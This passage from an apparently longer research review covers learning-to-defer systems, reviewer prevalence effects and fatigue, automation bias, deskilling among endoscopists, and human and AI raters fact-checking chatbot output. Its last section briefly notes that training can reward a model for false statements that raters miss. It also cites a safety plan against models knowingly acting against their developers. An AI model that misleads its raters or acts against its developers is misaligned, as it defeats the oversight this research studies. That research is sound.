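Pesenti and colleagues then tested how such a set affects the people who review it. They recruited members of the public online and analysed answers from 226. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth, after reading that an AI model had deferred all 150 because involving a person seemed better. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a set in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the images were smooth. The images for all three sets came from the same two pools, and participants never found out whether their answers were right.

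| Deferred set | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all 150 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other averages.)

Participants did worse on whichever class was common. This interaction between the mix and the class was highly significant, but the main effect of the mix was not (p = 0.74), even though accuracy on all 150 images was about ten points lower in the lopsided sets. The test for a main effect weights both classes equally, and with that weighting the three groups scored about 75%, 74% and 72%. So there is no good evidence that participants became worse at telling the galaxies apart. Accuracy fell in the lopsided sets because participants gave the rare answer too often, and nearly every image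 in those sets belonged to the common class.

In the set that was 90% smooth, participants called only about 57% of the images smooth. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have called about 67% smooth, and their accuracy would have been about 73% instead of 65%.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "A" to several exam questions in a row may start to doubt themselves and choose "B", because they expect the correct answers to be mixed. Similarly, someone who has just called eight galaxies smooth may feel that a non-smooth one is due.

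To test this, the researchers looked at the trials on which participants switched to the other answer. In the lopsided sets, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers, but the length of the run had no such effect in the balanced set.

However, the same pattern would appear if participants ignored their previous answers. In the set that was 90% smooth, most long runs of identical answers are runs of "smooth", so they usually end with a switch to "non-smooth". That switch is usually wrong because so few of the images are non-smooth. If answers were independent and had the accuracies in the table, a switch would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and about 43% of the time after five identical ones. The analysis is therefore weak evidence for a test-taker's effect. The drop in accuracy on the common class is much better established, because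 the researchers assigned the sets at random.

### Why rare targets usually have the opposite effect

Earlier research on visual search would predict the opposite result. Under the prevalence effect, people miss more targets when targets are rare, so they should be less accurate on the rare class. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) demonstrated this in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the normal workload than in that session.

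Feedback may explain why the galaxy experiment had the opposite result. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), many online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When they learned after each image whether they were right, they became more reluctant to report disease if it was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) also states that low prevalence can bias people in either direction, depending on feedback.

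The reversed effect is called prevalence-induced concept change. As examples of a category become rare, people expand the category to include things they previously left out. This would explain the galaxy results just as well as a test-taker's effect does, because participants without feedback may have widened their idea of a non-smooth galaxy when such galaxies were rare.

The galaxy experiment is a poor guide to how radiologists would respond to deferral. Its participants were lay people who got no feedback and had no reason to expect one class to dominate, while radiologists know that most diseases they look for are rare. Deferral would also make pneumothorax more common among the X-rays they read, though still far below 90%. If the usual prevalence effect applies, they would miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms. A simulation that reuses readings from an ordinary caseload, as the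 CoDoC tests did, captures neither change.

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. This is easy to try, but it could encourage reviewers to guess the common class and miss the rare one. Short practice sessions are another option. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) describes experiments in which people searched for rare targets in long blocks without feedback, with occasional short blocks where targets were common and feedback was immediate. The short blocks made people more willing to report a target, and the change lasted into the next long block.

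### What the deferral message tells the reviewer

Being told that a model has deferred a case may also affect the reviewer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

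Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people spent on each image. Showing the model's prediction lowered participants' accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average across the conditions with and without the note.

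The prediction did harm because the same images were difficult for people and the model. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so the prediction had fewer answers to correct. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which gives an average loss of 1.8 points. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, and with that mix the loss would be about 0.7 points.

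Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other tasks or for experts, and a newer study supports this doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which each have their own treatment.

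Clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the model's predictions or only some of them. In the second group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. Clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that a deferral was not an opinion either way. The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction.

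| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The deferral message prevented the unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions caused. But clinicians who saw it missed needed treatments as often as those who saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the instructions. Or the predictions still on the screen for the patient's other possible conditions may have drawn their attention away from the deferred one. In the camera experiment, each image had only one question, so there were no other predictions to distract reviewers.

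The comparison with unaided clinicians is less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because the cases without AI always came first. If clinicians took less care later in the survey, that could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. Experience with such tools may help, since missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used them in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced and inexperienced clinicians also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small to test the difference.

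### Reviewers who tire during a session

Accuracy can also change over a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. To deal with such changes, they add time to the usual deferral rule. At step t of a session, the system defers case x if

P_t(the reviewer is right about x) ≥ P(the model's best label for x is right).

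Only the reviewer's accuracy depends on the time of day. Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 85%. If the reviewer is right about such cases 92% of the time in the morning and 80% in the late afternoon, the system should defer the case in the morning and decide it itself in the late afternoon. If the reviewer stayed above 85% all day, the system would defer the case at any hour, so tracking the time would not change the decision.

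Mou and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one has a separate deferral output for every step, so a session of 50 cases needs 50 outputs. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps. At each step, the network receives the current case and whether the reviewer's latest checked answer was right. This feedback is available after every case during training, but in use it is available only for deferred cases, and only if someone checks the reviewer's answers soon enough.

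They compared both versions with ordinary learning to defer. The table gives the recurrent version's results, which were similar to the simpler version's.

| Task | Change in the reviewer's accuracy | Ordinary learning to defer | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | rise, then partial decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |
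| Hate speech | steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech | warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech | improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays, general | decline over each day | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | decline over each day | 0.774 | 0.806 |

The chest X-ray figures are areas under the ROC curve, and the others are team accuracy. All the reviewers in the table are simulated, and their errors are random regardless of the case. The tests therefore show that a system can adapt to when a reviewer errs, but they don't test whether it can adapt to a reviewer's blind spots.

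The CIFAR-10 reviewers are the most realistic, because their accuracy follows that of three real annotators. But the researchers picked those three from the only 18 annotators, out of 2,571, who became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session. The annotator with the sharp late decline, who produced the largest gain, had also failed the dataset's attention checks.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' actual answers. The gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though the smallest could be due to chance. The replay shows that the method can handle real errors, which depend partly on the image. But the researchers had calculated the accuracy curves used in training from these same answers, so the replay can't show whether the same person would tire in the same way in another session.

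Most of the gain came from knowing the reviewer's accuracy curve in advance. When the researchers withheld all information about the reviewer's recent answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Recent answers were more useful when the reviewer departed from the expected pattern. When the reviewer's accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points for five steps, using recent answers added 0.2 to 0.6 points during the dip. Even so, the advantage over ordinary learning to defer shrank, in one case from 2.2 points to 0.7.

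For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the timing of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The trainees' reports became less similar to the final, checked versions over the day, with a partial recovery around midday. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the range of accuracy of real radiologists, about 70% to 89%. At that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, which suggests that ordinary fatigue would have made little difference on this task. They then amplified the drift until the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied between about 50% and 100%, and they describe the result as a stress test. The hate-speech curves are entirely invented, and one of them falls from 100% to 55% in ten tweets.

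### When each deferral makes the next one less reliable

Mou and colleagues' simulated reviewers tire at the same rate however many cases they receive. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead assume that only deferred cases tire the reviewer. In their system, FALCON, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then follows

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀))),

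where n is the number of cases deferred so far, n₀ is the point where accuracy is halfway down from the peak to the floor, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of their example curves has a peak of 100%, a floor of 70% and a k of 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, n₀ is 37.5, so the reviewer is right 98% of the time after 10 deferred cases, 83% after 40 and 73% after 60.

A system then has to plan ahead, because every deferral makes the reviewer less accurate later. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of the first 20 deferred cases and 70% of any after that. Deferring a case on which the model is 90% sure gains 5 points of expected accuracy, but it uses up one of the 20. If a case arrives later on which the model is only 60% sure, deferring it would gain 35 points with a fresh reviewer but only 10 with a tired one. The system should therefore decide the easier case itself.

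FALCON learns to plan through reinforcement learning on many simulated sessions. It gets a point for each correct decision and a penalty if it defers too many cases or too few. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four methods that ignore fatigue. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, FALCON's average accuracy over all levels of coverage was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best of the others. On three other image datasets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers trained each method for a particular pattern of fatigue on CIFAR-100, FALCON led by 0.8 percentage points if the reviewer barely tired and 5.0 if the reviewer tired rapidly.

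These reviewers were simulated too. FALCON also did best with a fatigue curve based on a mammography study, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to simulated readings of colon tissue. They also assume that reviewers recover only between sessions and that every case is equally tiring, though deferred cases are usually harder than average. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, real people showed no decline over 150 images, which took them about ten minutes. A developer should therefore measure fatigue on the actual task before building a system around it.

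### Side effects of adapting to a tired reviewer

A system can observe the reviewer only on the cases it defers, so it may miss a recovery. Suppose a radiologist makes several mistakes before lunch and the system stops deferring cases. After a break, the radiologist may be as accurate as ever, but the system has no new answers from which to detect the change. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. If the radiologist is still making mistakes, each check risks an error, so a hospital might prefer to use cases with known answers.

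The other side effect is a loss of oversight. When the system takes over from a tired reviewer, the model is no more accurate than before. If it is right on 80% of some difficult cases and the tired reviewer on 75%, letting the model decide reduces errors, but one in five of its decisions will still be wrong and nobody will check them. The estimate of the reviewer's accuracy may also be wrong, for example if it relies on majority labels and most annotators misread a dialect.

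Mou and colleagues say that reviewers should be able to override the system. They also warn that an employer could use records of each reviewer's accuracy to monitor staff, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions. When there are several reviewers, they suggest keeping a separate record for each and sending each case to whoever is currently most reliable, so that a person still decides it. An organisation with only one reviewer could schedule a break, or hold non-urgent cases until the next morning.

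## Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

A reviewer who has relied on a model for months may do worse without it, even when rested. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

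Over-reliance occurs while the reviewer is using the model, whereas deskilling shows when the reviewer works without it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, where a learner never acquires a skill, and mis-skilling, where a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like the real one.

Radiology has clear evidence of over-reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In another study, ten readers' median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Neither experiment tested whether the readers had become worse at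 reading unaided. Sánchez found only one study in any medical specialty with direct evidence on that question, and it is described next.

### Detection before and after AI in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the centres were in a trial, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

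| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a regression that adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software was introduced (interval 11% to 47%).

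The regression can't rule out other causes, because nobody randomised the centres or the endoscopists to adopt AI. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, though more of them were men, which raises it. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

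The assisted colonoscopies are a partial check on the deskilling explanation. A change in workload or patients would lower detection on AI days too, and the assisted rate was 3.1 points below the rate before AI. That gap could also be due to chance, or to a loss of skill that the software only partly offset. The figures fit a general decline about as well as they fit deskilling.

A real loss of skill is compatible with the study's finding that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, although *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers the two hard to reconcile. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas were so rare that a fall of a fifth would also be well within the margin of error.

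Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months of partial AI use is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and focused when the software was off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term change "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who expect the software to spot polyps may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

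### No decline in Norway or Japan

Mori also worked on a trial that found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

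| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Their higher polyp detection rate afterwards is mostly an artefact, because those with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. Adjusted for who did each colonoscopy, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

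Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on AI, since it did not improve their detection.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre in Japan for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them unaided, matched for patient characteristics. Unaided detection did not decline. It improved among endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more and did not change significantly among the others. Timing can't explain this result, because the endoscopists alternated between AI and unaided work, as they did in Poland.

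Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary improvement over three years could hide a loss caused by AI. The matching was also imperfect. The unaided group had 31 invasive cancers and the AI group 16, a gap that *Reply to Henry and East* attributes mainly to unmeasured differences. The reply also concludes that studies of deskilling vary too much in method for a firm verdict. The Polish result is still a reason to measure unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes that skill.

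### Learning less in the first place

Randomised evidence is stronger for never-skilling than for deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learnt, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

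Removing AI can also reduce effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants with AI solved more of the first 12 fraction problems and skipped fewer than a control group, but solved fewer and skipped more after the AI was removed. Weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group in this first experiment because AI could give them the answers they needed to avoid exclusion, so the researchers designed a second experiment to address this problem.

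Lenharo also reports the clearest example of skills lost through long disuse, a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. After the firm removed it, they could no longer do several routine tasks.

The evidence on trainee endoscopists conflicts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear lasting benefit.

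### How a complementary model changes practice

None of these studies used a model trained to complement its reviewer, so the effect of such a model on reviewers' skill can only be inferred. Colonoscopy software assists with every examination on the days it is switched on, whereas a deferral rule changes which cases the reviewer sees.

In the worked example from the first section, Model 2 takes the rare cases, on which the reviewer is right only 60% of the time. The reviewer therefore gets no practice on the cases where they most need it. As long as Model 2 works, team accuracy stays at 94% even if the reviewer's accuracy on rare cases falls to 40%. But if Model 2 then breaks down, the reviewer working alone will score 84% instead of 88%. The reviewer will also be less able to notice when Model 2 starts making mistakes. And if the developer later refits the system to the reviewer's new answers,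 the reviewer's lower accuracy on rare cases will look like a reason for the model to keep them.

A system that decides easy cases and defers hard ones might preserve more expertise, because the reviewer keeps working on the hard ones. It could still harm beginners, who often learn from easy cases first. Experienced reviewers may also need to see ordinary cases regularly to remember what normal looks like.

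The reviewer in the example still handles all 800 common cases, so disuse alone should not damage their skill at those cases. But accuracy on them could still fall if the reviewer paid less attention, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect the endoscopists did, or if a replacement had trained with AI and never learned to do the work unaided. If the reviewer's accuracy on common cases is *a* per cent, team accuracy is 0.8*a* + 18 per cent.

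| Reviewer's accuracy on common cases | Team accuracy | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.0% | none |
| 91% | 90.8% | none (Model 1 alone is equally accurate) |
| 88% | 88.4% | Model 1 alone, at 90.8% |
| 85% | 86.0% | Model 1 alone, or even Model 2 alone, at 88.4% |

A four-point loss is enough to cancel the benefit of choosing the complementary model. At 85%, the team makes 140 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 60.

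### Why nobody notices the loss

The organisation's usual figures would not show this decline. Model 2 is as accurate as before, coverage is still 20%, and the reviewer still completes 800 cases. If the organisation records the reviewer's answer as the correct one, it counts the 80 extra errors as correct decisions.

Comparing assisted with unaided work only after adoption can hide a loss of unaided skill. A Polish clinic that made this comparison would have seen detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and might have credited the software with a gain of 2.9 points. Both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before adoption. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI colonoscopy may have hidden a similar loss, if the unaided endoscopists in the control groups had become worse through using AI on other patients.

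GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. This is good evidence that AI helps while it is available, but the study did not measure how the same endoscopists would now do without it. The first author, Jason Dominitz, lists deskilling among the open questions. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the study warns that AI could hide trainees' weaknesses until it is taken away.

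People may not notice the problem in themselves. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), some participants played a game with AI help and then without it. They did not do reliably better than the control group in the unaided rounds, but they rated their success there higher than the control group rated its own. Those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people solved logic puzzles faster with AI than they later did alone. People who had not asked for AI became slightly faster with practice.

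Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Better technology later let surgeons deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. That argument works for a skill nobody uses any more, but reviewers still need their skills if they decide deferred cases unaided every day or have to catch the model's errors.

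### Ways to preserve skill

Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The most common proposal is to work regularly with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this and separate audits of performance with and without AI. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-free sessions and competency tests for trainees.

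However, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI did cause the decline, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked without AI about half the time and showed no decline, so the right amount of unaided practice, if there is one, remains unknown. Unaided sessions might help more if endoscopists received feedback on what they missed.

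Seeded test cases have known answers and are mixed into a reviewer's ordinary work. Evans and colleagues showed this is feasible by inserting 100 mammograms into a breast-screening service. Tests for endoscopists would need recorded videos, because adenomas can't be inserted into patients. An organisation needs about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 91%, which may mean pooling results from several reviewers. Sánchez also recommends auditing unaided competence but calls this a proposal that still needs validation.

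Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's, as pathologists did in one arrangement of the English prostate study. This gives them practice on every case and leaves a record of their unaided performance. However, reviewers who know the model will answer next may take less care over the first reading. Independent first readings are also hard to arrange in colonoscopy because the software marks polyps as they appear.

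A deferral system could use the same idea for the cases it has taken over. Suppose the reviewer in the example also reads 20 of the 200 rare cases. If the reviewer's answers are final, the team makes about 6 more errors per 1,000 cases. If the reviewer answers first but the model's answer is final, and the reviewer then learns the confirmed result, the team makes no additional errors and the practice only takes time. Whether 20 cases would be enough to maintain the skill would need to be tested.

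AI could also teach instead of just answering. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to think about when to hand work to an AI assistant. On a later unaided test, people who had received this feedback scored close to, but not above, a control group that had never used AI. According to the paper, assistants that withhold answers or respond with questions have also prevented losses without producing gains in earlier work. A more direct test would be to train a reviewer on confirmed examples of the cases they are known to miss, then measure their accuracy without the model. If it rose far enough, the developer would have less reason to take those cases away from the reviewer.

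## Human raters and AI raters checking the outputs of AI systems

AI developers also need reviewers, called raters, to judge what their models write and do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If raters overlook false statements, training can reward the model for making them. Developers also use human judgements to measure how often a finished model is wrong and to check AI raters, which are models that judge other models' outputs.

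*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. To stop a model from knowingly acting against its developers' intentions, the plan begins with good oversight of the model's outputs. Developers then use that oversight to improve the model. The researchers see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at a human level, so for sufficiently powerful systems they want AI to help humans check the outputs, an approach called amplified oversight.

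Developers could also replace human raters with AI raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this shift has economic causes and makes human feedback a less reliable way to correct models. Human raters alone are not enough either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, people's approval does not show that an answer is correct.

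Three studies, all involving Rishub Jain, tested whether human and AI raters make fewer errors together. They mostly tested deferral rules and forms of assistance. The main exception is the most recent study's router, which learned from records of when people and a model were right. None of the studies trained the answering model to be strong where its raters are weak, which Wilder and colleagues did with lymph-node slides.

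### Fact-checking with an AI rater

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how well people and an AI rater could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote in real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written examples of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers trained it to fact-check well, without accounting for where other raters make mistakes.

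The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the rater's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence is 61%. This measures consistency, so an AI rater that makes the same mistake every time would appear certain. On these sentences, however, confidence matched accuracy fairly well.

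The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six of them reached 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI rater.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while the crowdworkers' majority was right on 71.3% of them. Letting the crowdworkers decide those sentences raised team accuracy to 89.3%. This is complementarity, but the gain over the AI rater is only 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. At the crowdworkers' average speed, the 280 sentences took about 60 hours to rate, or two hours for each error removed.

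The AI rater decided the other 1,638 sentences alone and got about 125 of them wrong. Humans could not correct those errors under this rule, so even perfect human raters would have brought the team to only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI rater, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

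### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences it was unsure about, even though people were more accurate on those sentences. They compared ten separate groups of about 70 crowdworkers each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual crowdworkers in three of the groups.

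| What the raters saw | AI rater right | AI rater wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

The reasoning and verdict caused over-reliance. They raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI rater was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI rater was wrong. The AI rater was right on only 60% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On a set where it was right 90% of the time, the same changes would have raised accuracy by about 12 points. The best form of assistance therefore depends on which cases the deferral rule sends to people.

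Showing human raters only the evidence helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that a search can turn up useful material even if the AI rater draws the wrong conclusion from it. A human rater who sees only the quotations can use that material without having to reject a mistaken argument.

Other forms of assistance were less useful. Search results alone made almost no difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance, but their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of the unaided group. The researchers note that the opposing arguments gave raters a lot of text to read, and that they had not trained the model to argue both sides.

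The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm from reasoning and verdicts was significant (p < 0.001), and it persisted when the researchers offered another set of raters a bonus for accuracy. The benefit of quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Among raters offered a bonus, those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and unaided ones 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

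These groups were too small for reliable majority votes, so Jain and colleagues reran the evidence version with 264 raters. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised team accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points above the team with unaided raters. The quotations may not explain all of that difference. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had more practice than those in the original unaided round.

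### When practised raters stopped benefiting

Practice can make raters more accurate. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool had more experience of fact-checking, and unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the earlier comparison.

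| Assistance for practised raters | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Dividing the sentences still helped, but evidence no longer added a significant benefit. The fullest version, which included the confidence score, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters already got more answers right, so correct advice could fix fewer mistakes and bad advice could mislead them more often.

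The team with unaided raters now scored 90.3%, even though each sentence had fewer ratings than in the first round, so much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice.

These raters became more accurate over time, unlike the endoscopists in the Polish study. But the researchers compared whole rounds and did not report how individuals changed, so better raters may have been more likely to return. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Whatever the reason, a developer who chose a form of assistance by testing it on beginners would need to test it again as the workforce changed.

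The effect of practice is hard to separate from other improvements in a working system. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a live system in which human reviewers and an AI judge improved together, with the human reviewers' scores rising by 0.11 to 0.16. During the same period, the company revised its guidelines, trained its reviewers and released new versions of the judge, so it is impossible to tell from the data which change was responsible.

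### Smaller gains across a wider range of tasks

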